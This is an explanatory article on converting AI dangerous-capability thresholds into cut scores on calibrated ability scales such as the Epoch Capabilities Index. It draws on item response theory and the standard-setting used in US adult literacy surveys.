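# Expressing dangerous capability thresholds as points on a calibrated AI ability scale

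## What capability thresholds and ability scales are

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer or a government has said a model needs stronger safeguards. The ability might be helping people make biological weapons, breaking into computer networks, or doing AI research without human staff. Ability scales come from educational testing. A statistical model uses results from many tests to estimate a single number for each test taker's ability, and places each test's difficulty on the same scale. Researchers use these scales mainly to follow AI progress from year to year. Placing a threshold on the scale would show how far any model is above or below it, including models that never took the test used for that threshold.

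### How developers state thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy paired capability levels with the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before a model reached the next level. Frameworks like this later became a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

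The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the thresholds but weakens the commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The thresholds are mostly described in prose. One covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these systems, Anthropic plans to filter user requests and model answers, control access, continually try to break its own defences, and tighten security. A higher threshold, for novel weapons, is reached when a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the few hundred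 leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

Such safeguards can determine who gets to use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for cyber or biomedical work have to apply.

Evaluators cannot test a phrase like "significantly help" directly, so they choose a test to stand in for it and a required success rate, the share of attempts or tasks a model must pass for the threshold to count as met. For example, they might write fifty laboratory troubleshooting problems and treat the threshold as met once a model solves 80% of them. Anthropic's policy does not set the tests and success rates in advance. The company writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail"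 on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

The policy comes closest to a measurable rule in its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for models to replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities to double, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic defines the doubling as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. One of its baselines is the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes, the February wording could also have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is probably much easier to achieve, and an April revision ruled out that reading. Applying the revised test requires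 a measure of aggregate capabilities.

According to the same log, Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. But it conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", which is a reason to want numerical thresholds.

An ability scale helps with only part of this problem. The biology thresholds are about how much a model adds to what people can do, but most tests measure what the model can do by itself. If the fifty troubleshooting problems are a bad proxy for help with a weapon, placing them on a scale doesn't make them a better one. Once evaluators have accepted a test, the scale can express its pass mark in a unit that applies to other models and other tests.

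### Why a raw pass rate is a poor yardstick

If a capability threshold is set as a percentage score, whether a model reaches it depends on the tasks as well as the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published scores on three mathematics tests that show this. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems run up to research level. GPT-4 would therefore have met a threshold of "80% in mathematics" if the test were GSM8K, and GPT-5 would have fallen short of it if the test were FrontierMath.

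Percentage scores can also fail to separate models near the top and bottom of a benchmark's range. GPT-5 mini at its high setting and GPT-5 at medium both scored 87% on the mock AIME, though Epoch AI put them about six points apart on its overall index (introduced below). Near the ceiling, a large difference in ability produces little or no difference in score. The same happens near the floor. Ho, Denain and colleagues, whose paper supplies the scale used in much of what follows, point out that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath. The ceiling may be below 100% because some benchmarks contain wrong answer keys, and the floor may be above zero because guessing on four-option questions is right about a quarter of the time.

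A gain of ten percentage points on a test does not correspond to a fixed improvement in ability. Going from 45% to 55% may take a slight improvement, while going from 89% to 99% may take a very large one, and neither figure applies to a different test.

### The item response curve

Psychometricians met the same difficulty with school examinations, where pupils sit papers of unequal hardness and somebody still has to rank them. Their answer, item response theory, models the chance that a given test taker answers a given question correctly. A common version uses one S-shaped curve:

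P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P is the probability that a test taker of a given ability succeeds on a question of a given difficulty. Ability and difficulty share a unit, so one can be subtracted from the other. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and P is 50%, so a question's difficulty is the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of success. The slope, a, sets how fast P rises as ability moves past that point. With a slope of 1, a test taker succeeds 73% of the time at one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units, and 95% at three. The curve flattens toward both ends and never reaches 0% or 100%.

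The odds of success are P divided by 1 − P. Under this formula, each extra unit of ability multiplies those odds by the same factor, exp(a), wherever on the scale the test taker starts. Steps on an ability scale are equal in this sense. This equality is an assumption built into the curve rather than an empirical finding about models.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty on Epoch's index, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

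| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A ten-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by about eight on ARC-AGI and by little more than two on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply near an ability of 145 and hardly at all elsewhere, while WeirdML separates them weakly over a wide range. Converting a required success rate into an ability threshold requires both the benchmark's difficulty and the slope of its curve.

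No one observes abilities, difficulties or slopes directly. Calibration estimates the difficulties and slopes, and it relies on some models taking more than one test. A model that scores 87% on one test and 25% on another gives evidence that the second is harder. Enough such comparisons establish how far apart the two tests are in difficulty. A new model that has taken only the harder test can then be placed on the same scale as models that have taken only the easier one.

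### The Rosetta scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied this idea to AI models in bulk. Their equation is the item response curve with a benchmark in place of the question:

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Sigmoid is shorthand for the S-curve above, and "capability" is the paper's word for ability. The data were 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. The team dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since such a model does little to link the benchmarks to one another. They then used a least-squares fit, with a mild penalty on extreme values, to find the 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. The fit did not use release dates or computing power, yet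 the abilities are in an order that users of the models would recognise: 1.40 for Claude 2.0, 1.60 for the first GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o, and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting.

The fit used each model's average score on a whole benchmark. Classical item response theory uses right and wrong answers to single questions, but for many AI benchmarks nobody has released those. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with around 16,000 questions, therefore contributes one number per model. Splitting a benchmark arbitrarily in two would give its contents double weight, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike for a single question, the slope for a benchmark mostly reflects how widely the difficulty of its questions varies, so a test that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallow curve. An expected score of 50% also no longer implies an even chance on each question. A model might answer the easier half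 reliably and fail all the rest, which is a problem if the dangerous tasks are in the harder half.

The zero and unit of the scale are conventions, because the data do not determine them. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predicted scores, unchanged. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense sentence completion, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit on the Rosetta scale is therefore the gain in ability that multiplies the odds on WinoGrande by about 2.7. Another test could have been used, and an ability of zero does not mean no ability. The convention is harmless within one fit, but two separately fitted sets of tests will each have their own zero and unit.

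Two weaknesses of the fit matter for thresholds. First, it probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. Few models had done well on them, so most of the scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve, which gives little information about where the middle is. New tests of dangerous capabilities tend to be in the same position. Second, models are uneven in ways that a single number can't capture. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, the pattern was reversed. The fit is decent on average, with predicted scores accounting for 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. But a threshold is usually about one narrow domain, and the average across domains can be a poor guide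 to it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI runs a continuously updated version of the same method, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The equation is the one above, and the visible difference is the choice of zero and unit, which Epoch set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These anchors put the scores in a convenient range, and Epoch AI says it may revisit them. The index has no maximum.

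The same two models are about 0.84 apart on the Rosetta scale, so one Rosetta unit is roughly 24 ECI points. The first GPT-4, at 1.60 on the Rosetta scale, would then score 125 on the ECI. Epoch AI listed it at 126 in a 2026 table, so the two scales agree well here despite different data.

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch changed how it estimates the index. The older procedure looked for the single best value of every ability, difficulty and slope. The new one estimates a range of plausible values for all of them together, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. A model's published score is now the average of its range, and comes with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. Each benchmark also gets its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks count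 for less. The scores changed little, by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The new method can also give the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Regulators would presumably like to have the same kind of estimate for whether a model is above a capability threshold.

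As of November 2026 the record was 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 set on its release, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169.

The uncertainty in such figures varies widely between models in Epoch AI's 2026 table, which predates the Bayesian revision. The two anchors have no interval because Epoch fixes them by definition, and every other interval measures a position relative to them. GPT-5.1, which is next to an anchor, had a 90% interval 2.3 points wide. The interval for Claude Fable 5, at 162, was 6.4 points wide, and the interval for a weak and sparsely tested model from 2023 was 39 points wide. The frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the uncertainty on Claude Fable 5 equals five or six months of progress. The strongest models keep moving away from the anchors, and a threshold that no model has reached yet is even further away.

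A model's ECI score can also change when the model has not. Epoch AI fits the whole index jointly, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others. Lee reported a score of 166 for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by November the score was 169. A safeguard required at an ECI of 168 would not have applied to Astra at first, but would have by November. Epoch also lowers perfect benchmark scores to 99.9% before the fit, because the S-curve never reaches 100%, and Tim H (2026) showed in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. The index can still be useful, but a threshold in ECI points needs a date and a version.

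Here too, the single number hides differences between domains. Lee put Astra at 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A high score also does not show which practical thresholds a model meets. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and no one could have known that from the number 174 alone. Placing a threshold on the scale requires estimating the difficulty and slope of its tasks from test takers whose abilities are already known. The cut score is the ability at which a test taker can expect to reach the required success rate on those tasks. For any given threshold, the questions are then where the cut score lies on the scale and how precisely it is known.

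## Examination pass marks: turning a required success rate into an ability

Educational testers faced much the same problem long before anyone needed cut scores for AI. They had to turn a description of what a candidate should be able to do into a cut score, which is a number on an ability scale. Two US government surveys of adult literacy show how this conversion works and how much the result depends on the required success rate. The 1992 survey used 80%, while the 2003 survey used 67% after a long argument.

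### The bookmark method

Lewis, Mitzel and Green devised the bookmark method in 1996, and within a few years more than half of US states were using it for school tests, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005). The council, which advises the US government on science, had set up a committee to recommend how to report the 2003 literacy results.

The method starts with a booklet of calibrated tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest. Each member of an expert panel reads a description of a level, such as "basic literacy", and pictures a person who only just fits it. The panel member then goes through the tasks in order, judging whether that person would be likely to get each one right, and places a bookmark before the first task where the answer is no. The tasks before the bookmark are those a barely qualified candidate should master.

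"Likely" needs a numerical definition, because every test taker has some chance of success on every task. The method's developers recommend 67%. A panel member's cut score is then the ability at which a test taker has a 67% chance of success on the bookmarked task. Panel members place their bookmarks three times. They work alone at first, then discuss the results at tables of about five, and before the last round they see what share of the population would fall below the cut scores. The median of the final placements becomes the panel's cut score.

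In an older method, named after the psychometrician William Angoff, experts estimate the borderline candidate's chance of success on every task, which many find hard. With the bookmark method, they only have to decide where to stop. This method would suit capability thresholds described in prose. Biosecurity specialists could go through a booklet of calibrated laboratory tasks and mark the point at which a model would "significantly help" someone with an undergraduate degree. Their answer would still be a judgement. The National Research Council notes that the testing field recognises no "correct" standards, and that the result depends on the method, how the organisers run it and who is on the panel.

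### The rule for one task

The cut score for a single task follows from the item response curve. If a test taker must succeed with probability p, the odds of success must be p / (1 − p), and the curve makes these odds equal to exp(slope × (ability − difficulty)). Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives

cut score = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope

At a required rate of 50% the logarithm is zero, so the cut score equals the difficulty. The cut score is above the difficulty by 0.7/slope at 67%, 1.4/slope at 80%, 2.9/slope at 95% and 4.6/slope at 99%. The distances are symmetric around 50%, so a required rate of 20% puts the cut score 1.4/slope below the difficulty.

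One task in the 1992 survey asked people to write a short letter about an error on a credit card bill. On the survey's 0 to 500 scale, the National Research Council places this task at 246 if the required success rate is 50%, 264 if it is 67% and 280 if it is 80%. The three figures differ only because the required rate changes, since the task and the readers are the same. A slope of about 0.041 per point reproduces all three.

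Because tasks have different slopes, the required rate can change which of two tasks is harder. Kolstad's *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention* lists the positions of many of the survey's tasks at several rates. At 50%, finding an unfamiliar theme in a short poem is at 305 and contrasting two editorials about fuel-efficient cars is at 326. At 80%, the poem task is at 363 and the editorial task is at 360. The poem task has the shallower curve, so its position rises faster as the required rate increases. A bookmark panel using an 80% rule would therefore see these two tasks in the opposite order from a panel using 50%.

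AI benchmarks differ in the same way. Requiring 80% success gives an ECI cut score of about 163 for WeirdML and about 152 for ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty but a steeper slope. Requiring 95% would raise the cut score for WeirdML to about 182, well above the record ECI score of 174, and the cut score for ARC-AGI to 159, which several models have exceeded.

### 80% or 67%

The 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey tested 26,000 adults on everyday reading and arithmetic. Its designers placed each task at the ability that gives an 80% chance of success. They looked for points where the tasks became noticeably more complex, and used these rather than expert panels to draw boundaries between five levels at 225, 275, 325 and 375. On the scale for reading prose, about 20% of adults were in the lowest level and another 27% in the next. Public discussion treated these two levels as inadequate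 literacy, although most of the people in them had said they read and wrote English "well" or "very well".

Kolstad, who worked at the government centre responsible for the survey, recalculated the prose results with other required success rates, keeping roughly the same kinds of task in each level.

| Required success rate | Boundaries between levels | Adults in the lowest level | Adults in the highest level |
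|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 225, 275, 325, 375 | 20% | 3% |
| 65% | 202, 250, 297, 345 | 13% | 12% |
| 50% | 183, 230, 274, 320 | 9% | 24% |
| 20% | 142, 185, 223, 261 | 5% | 62% |

Each person's reading ability is the same in every row. Lowering the required success rate from 80% to 65% moves the boundaries by 23 to 30 points, while the standard error of the national average prose score was 0.7 points. The survey measured the population very precisely but reported the results in categories that depended on a convention few readers knew about.

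The survey's analysts chose 80% for two reasons. A 1985 survey of young adults had used it, and they wanted comparable results. They also thought that somebody with an even chance on a task had not mastered it, and they wanted to avoid crediting people with skills they lacked. Kolstad found neither reason convincing. Analysts can recalculate old results at a new rate, so comparability doesn't require keeping the old one. The mastery argument supports any rate well above 50%, including 70% or 85%, which would give quite different results. A high rate also classes many people as unable to do tasks that they would usually get right.

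Many users of the survey wanted to report what adults *can't* do. Kolstad argued that to be confident of this, they would need a low success rate, such as 20%, so that people below the boundary have little chance of success. By this standard, only 5% of adults were unable to do the tasks in the lowest level. Another 15% had between a 20% and an 80% chance of success.

I think this is the most important lesson of the literacy dispute for capability thresholds.

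A developer that releases a model without extra safeguards is relying on the claim that the model can't do the dangerous task, but a model just below an 80% cut score succeeds almost four times in five. A strict rate suits licensing examinations, where passing an unqualified candidate is the more serious mistake. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the more serious mistake is to class a capable model as incapable, and a stricter rate makes this more likely. On a test with WeirdML's slope, raising the required rate from 20% to 80% raises the cut score by about 35 ECI points, or two and a half years of progress at the recent pace.

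The choice of rate can change a bookmark panel's cut score, although in principle it need not. Experts with a fixed idea of the borderline person should stop earlier in the booklet when the rule is 80% than when it is 50%, and arrive at the same cut score. The National Research Council's committee tested this in July 2004 by giving groups of panel members different rates. The groups placed their bookmarks in nearly the same places, so their cut scores differed. For the "intermediate" level in quantitative literacy, the median cut score was 349 in the 80% group, 307 in the 67% group and 284 in the 50% group, which would have put 89%, 68% and 52% of adults below the level. Each group had only nine or ten members, but the National Research Council reports that the differences between cut scores were generally statistically significant across the experiment. In a questionnaire afterwards, 27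 of 37 panel members knew which way they should move the bookmark for a different rate, so most seem to have understood the idea but been unable to move the bookmark by the right amount. Whoever chooses the rate for an AI threshold would therefore probably determine much of the result, even if independent experts place the bookmarks.

The committee found no evidence in the data that one rate was better than another. It rejected 50% largely because panel members found it hard to work with, and 80% because it was too strict for a survey that makes no decisions about individuals. That left 67%, the usual value. The National Research Council adds that this rate would not be right everywhere, and that people in the health field would argue for 80% because using medical materials correctly is so important.

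Some literacy specialists were likely to see the change as lowering the standards. The committee called this a misunderstanding, because the required success rate doesn't change the test or anyone's score. But it does change who counts as having a skill. In eight of the nine comparisons in the committee's experiment, the 67% group set a lower cut score than the 80% group.

Another argument for 67% was that a correct answer to an open question provides the most information about ability when the chance of success is two thirds. *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67* shows that the formula behind this argument is wrong, and that correct and incorrect answers are equally informative under the relevant model ("RP67" is testers' shorthand for a required success rate of 67%). With the item response curve used here, the information is slope² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest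 when P is 50%. The main remaining argument for 67% is that people find it easy to understand. Lin (2006), in *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards*, listed the choice and understanding of the rate among the method's unresolved issues.

The committee's final cut scores for prose were 210, 265 and 340, which separate four levels from "below basic" to "advanced". Applied to the 1992 data, they put about 14% of adults in the top level, compared with 3% under the old system. Only part of that increase comes from the required success rate, because the committee had also rewritten the levels. According to *Performance Levels for the 2003 National Assessment of Adult Literacy*, the government accepted the recommendations with small changes and renamed the top level "proficient".

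### Requirements that cover several tasks

Capability tests usually contain many tasks, so an 80% success rate can mean several things. Suppose an evaluator has five tasks with difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, all with a slope of 1.

If the requirement is an average score, the evaluator adds up the five curves:

expected total = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅

Each curve rises with ability, so the expected total does too, and exactly one ability makes it 4 out of 5. No simple formula gives this ability, but trial and error finds it quickly. An ability of 2.4 gives an expected total of 3.6, which is too low, and 3.1 gives 4.1, which is too high. The answer is 2.9, where the chances of success on the five tasks are 98%, 95%, 87%, 72% and 48%.

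Other readings of the same requirement give different cut scores:

| What "80%" refers to | Cut score | Expected average over the five tasks at that ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing at least one task in one run through the five | −0.6 | 24% |
| Chance of passing the middle task | 2.4 | 73% |
| Average score over all five | 2.9 | 80% |
| Chance of passing at least four in one run | 3.1 | 82% |
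| Chance of passing the hardest task | 4.4 | 93% |
| Chance of passing all five in one run | 4.9 | 96% |

The figures for the middle and hardest tasks come from the rule for one task, which gives 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 and 3 + 1.4 = 4.4. For all five tasks in one run, the evaluator multiplies the five chances of success and finds the ability at which the product is 0.8.

The right reading depends on the danger. If the tasks are successive steps in making a weapon and a failure at any step ends the attempt, the last row applies. If they are five separate ways into a computer network, one success may be enough and the first row applies. An average suits neither case well. A model that just meets the 80% average fails the hardest task more than half the time, which matters a great deal if that task is the one that stops amateurs. The wording of the threshold must therefore be settled before anyone calculates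 a cut score. Allowing repeated attempts at the same task would change the figures again.

The rows about a single run assume that outcomes are independent given ability, meaning that once the model's ability is known, its success on one task gives no further information about the others. This assumption often fails when tasks share a tool or a piece of knowledge. In the extreme case, a model that passes the hardest task always passes the rest, so passing all five is no harder than passing the hardest one, and the cut score falls from 4.9 to 4.4. The average doesn't depend on this assumption, because expected scores add up whether or not the outcomes are related.

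Evaluators often know only the difficulty and slope of a whole benchmark, not of each task. They can use these in the rule for one task to get an approximate cut score. The single S-curve that best matches the five tasks near their centre has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 0.68. It gives a cut score of 3.0 for an 80% average, close to the exact 2.9. For a 95% average, it gives 5.3, compared with the exact 4.7.

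### Guessing floors

Testers allow for guessing on multiple-choice questions by raising the bottom of the curve to a floor, which is about 0.25 for four options:

P = floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The rule for the cut score becomes

cut score = difficulty + ln((p − floor) / (1 − p)) / slope

Difficulty in these two formulas is the ability that gives a score halfway between the floor and 100%, which is 62.5% with four options. In that case, a required rate of 80% puts the cut score 1.0/slope above the difficulty, compared with 1.4/slope under the plain rule. An evaluator who forgot the floor would therefore set the threshold too high and apply safeguards too late. A required rate of 50% puts the cut score 0.7/slope below the difficulty. At 25% or less there is no cut score, because guessing is enough.

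A 1990 survey of job seekers that used the same kind of prose tasks shows the effect. In one question, about returning an appliance, people had to pick the best of several notes, and the estimated floor was 27%. The National Research Council lists the question's position at an 80% success rate as 275. Without the floor, the same difficulty and slope would put it at about 284.

Another way to deal with guessing is to raise the required rate. Kolstad reports that in 1995 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's regular survey of school pupils, adopted 65% for open questions and 74% for multiple choice. The two rates are consistent, because a pupil who has a 65% chance of knowing the answer and otherwise guesses among four options will be right 74% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an 80% requirement on a four-option biology test corresponds to 73% on open questions.

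### Errors in the cut score

Errors in the estimated difficulty and slope both carry over into the cut score. An error in difficulty moves the cut score by the same amount whatever the required rate. An error in slope has no effect at 50%, because the slope drops out of the rule there, but its effect grows as the rate moves away from 50% in either direction. For a task with a slope of 1, suppose the standard error is 0.3 for the difficulty and 0.2 for the slope, and that the two errors are independent:

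| Required success rate | Distance of cut score above difficulty | Approximate standard error of cut score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 67% | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.97 |

The literacy survey shows the same pattern, but the effect is smaller because the survey had thousands of test takers. For the credit card letter, the 95% interval was 3 points wide at a required rate of 50%, 4 points at 67% and 5 points at 80%. The National Research Council notes that the uncertainty becomes very large at 90%, 95% or 99%, which is doubtless why testers never consider such rates. AI developers may well want rates that high, for example to describe a model that carries out an attack reliably, and they have far fewer test takers to calibrate with.

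High required success rates also make the result depend on the exact shape of the curve. Some testers use an S-curve derived from the normal distribution, which, when suitably scaled, never differs from the one used here by more than a percentage point. The two curves give almost the same ability for an 80% requirement. At 99%, the normal version gives an ability 4.0 above the difficulty instead of 4.6. No realistic amount of AI test data could show which curve is right.

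Evaluators can make the cut score less sensitive to errors in the slope by choosing harder tasks and requiring a lower success rate. With a slope of 1, requiring 95% success on a task of difficulty 0 gives the same cut score as requiring 50% success on a task of difficulty 2.9. However, the difficulty of a task is poorly known when few models have passed it.

Disagreement among experts can matter more than any of these statistical errors. The committee's bookmark sessions in effect repeated the same exercise four times, so it could estimate how far the cut scores would move with another panel. For prose, the National Research Council gives a 95% interval of 200.5 to 225.5 for the "basic" cut score and 333.5 to 377.8 for "advanced". These intervals are 25 and 44 points wide, compared with 5 points for the position of the letter task. A few panel members thought that anyone at the advanced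 level should answer every question correctly, so in effect they set no cut score for it. The survey also had too few hard tasks to show where that level began. Evaluators will have the same problem if the ability that worries them is above their hardest calibrated task.

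## Human experts placed on Epoch's scale

Evaluators can set a threshold by giving the tasks to real people, rather than having a bookmark panel imagine a borderline candidate. The people's score becomes the required success rate, so a model meets the threshold when it does as well as, say, people with a PhD in the subject. On a calibrated scale, researchers can also estimate the ability of a group of people who have taken some of the same benchmarks as AI models, and use that estimate as a cut score.

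At first, neither the Rosetta scale nor the ECI had a human reference point. Ho and colleagues suggested interpreting ability scores by comparing them to familiar improvements between models. For example, o1-mini at its high setting is half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. A reply in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledged that the index had no human baseline. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to supply one in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*.

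### Groups of people as test takers

The researchers added groups of people to the Rosetta data as if each group were another AI model. The scores came from earlier studies that gave people the same benchmarks. The researchers then used the usual fit to estimate each group's ability. For a group with one score, this is nearly the same as the previous section's rule for one task, with the group's score as the required success rate. For a group with several scores, the estimate is a compromise between the abilities those scores imply.

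The Policy Lab used four levels of expertise, based on how benchmark papers usually describe their participants. Average humans are crowd workers, many from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or other non-specialists. Skilled generalists have an advanced education in another field. Domain experts have PhD-level expertise or work in the field professionally. Top performers are people such as Fields medallists, the top 5% of test takers, or whoever got the best result. Committees are groups whose answers are combined, usually by majority vote or as an average team score.

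| Group | Estimated ability | Listed scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

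GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, above the domain expert and below the committee. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the domain expert at 2.54, and Claude 3 Opus was slightly above the skilled generalist. The Policy Lab fitted a straight line to the scores of the three best models at each date. The line passes the average human in December 2022, the skilled generalist in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025. It reaches the top performer around October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval does not include uncertainty about the top performer's position on the scale.

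### What the five numbers rest on

Ho and colleagues required models to have scores on four benchmarks. Of the five human groups, only the skilled generalist meets that requirement. The domain expert has three scores, but two are from the same benchmark. The average human had a third score, 79.7% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but the Policy Lab removed that benchmark from the main analysis, for reasons explained below.

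The average human's two remaining scores suggest different levels of ability. On MMLU, 34.5% is only a little better than guessing among four options, while 88.4% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, is a good result. ScienceQA had a difficulty of 0.776 on the Rosetta scale, and the Policy Lab made it the new reference point after removing WinoGrande. If ScienceQA kept that difficulty, which seems likely because the models' scores changed little, an ability of 0.55 predicts a score below 50% on it. The crowd workers scored 88%, so 0.55 poorly describes how they did.

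A domain expert's place on the scale depends on which domain experts took GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Experts who had or were studying for PhDs in the relevant subject scored 81.2%, while PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited scored 69.7%. The log-odds of these scores are 1.46 and 0.83, so the two groups are 0.63/slope apart on the scale. With a slope between those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, that is three to eight ECI points, or roughly three to seven months of progress at the frontier. OpenAI uses 70% as its expert baseline and compares it with GPT-4's 39% and GPT-5.2's 92%. A model that scored 75% would be above OpenAI's baseline but below the first group's score. The expert score on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's creators.

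The skilled generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though they had or were pursuing PhDs in other subjects and had incentives to do well. A curve with a guessing floor has no position for such a score. The Rosetta equation has no floor, so it places the generalists 1.27/slope below the benchmark's difficulty. But it would place someone who answered at random 1.10/slope below the difficulty, and therefore above the generalists. The score shows only that the questions were too hard for this group.

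At the other extreme, 96.8% on GSM8K is so close to the ceiling that it mostly sets a lower limit on ability. The four scores also come from different people: the non-expert PhDs, a single computer science student who took MATH, college students who used unfamiliar software for OSWorld, and annotators who had passed a qualifying exam for GSM8K, so the ability of 1.54 does not describe any actual person or group.

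The top performer's position on the scale is the least secure. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) is the source of the 90% score on MATH. The researchers gave university students 20 randomly chosen problems and one hour to solve them, calculating by hand. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two through small arithmetic errors. Another participant, who did not like mathematics, got 8 right, which is the source of the 40% score for skilled generalists. The problems came from all levels of MATH, but the Policy Lab entered both results as scores on the hardest level.

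A score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 70% to 97%, a range that spans 2.7/slope on the ability scale. The MATH researchers also thought an expert with enough time should in theory get everything right. The other top-performer score comes from a leading player of GeoBench, a game of working out where an image was taken. Models with abilities well below 4.53 already score above 90% on MATH, so this group's high placement probably comes from GeoBench, which is a weak basis for a cut score in biology or cybersecurity.

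The committee's two scores measure different things. The 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems solved by at least one team. The teams were made up of about 40 exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, who had four and a half hours and internet access. The 79.6% on PRBench Finance, a benchmark of professional finance tasks, is the rate at which human experts agreed with one another, not their success rate on the tasks. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short answers, found no reliable relationship between how well human graders agreed on a question and how well language models graded it.

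The study's error margins don't cover these problems. Following Ho and colleagues, the Policy Lab moved each ability until the error of the fit rose by 5%. It calls the resulting range a 95% confidence interval, but a 5% rise in error doesn't correspond to a 95% probability. The procedure also treats the human scores as fixed, so it can't show how much an ability would change if other experts had taken the test.

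### When the average human beats the experts

The abilities in the table come from a reduced set of benchmarks. When the researchers included all the benchmarks, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

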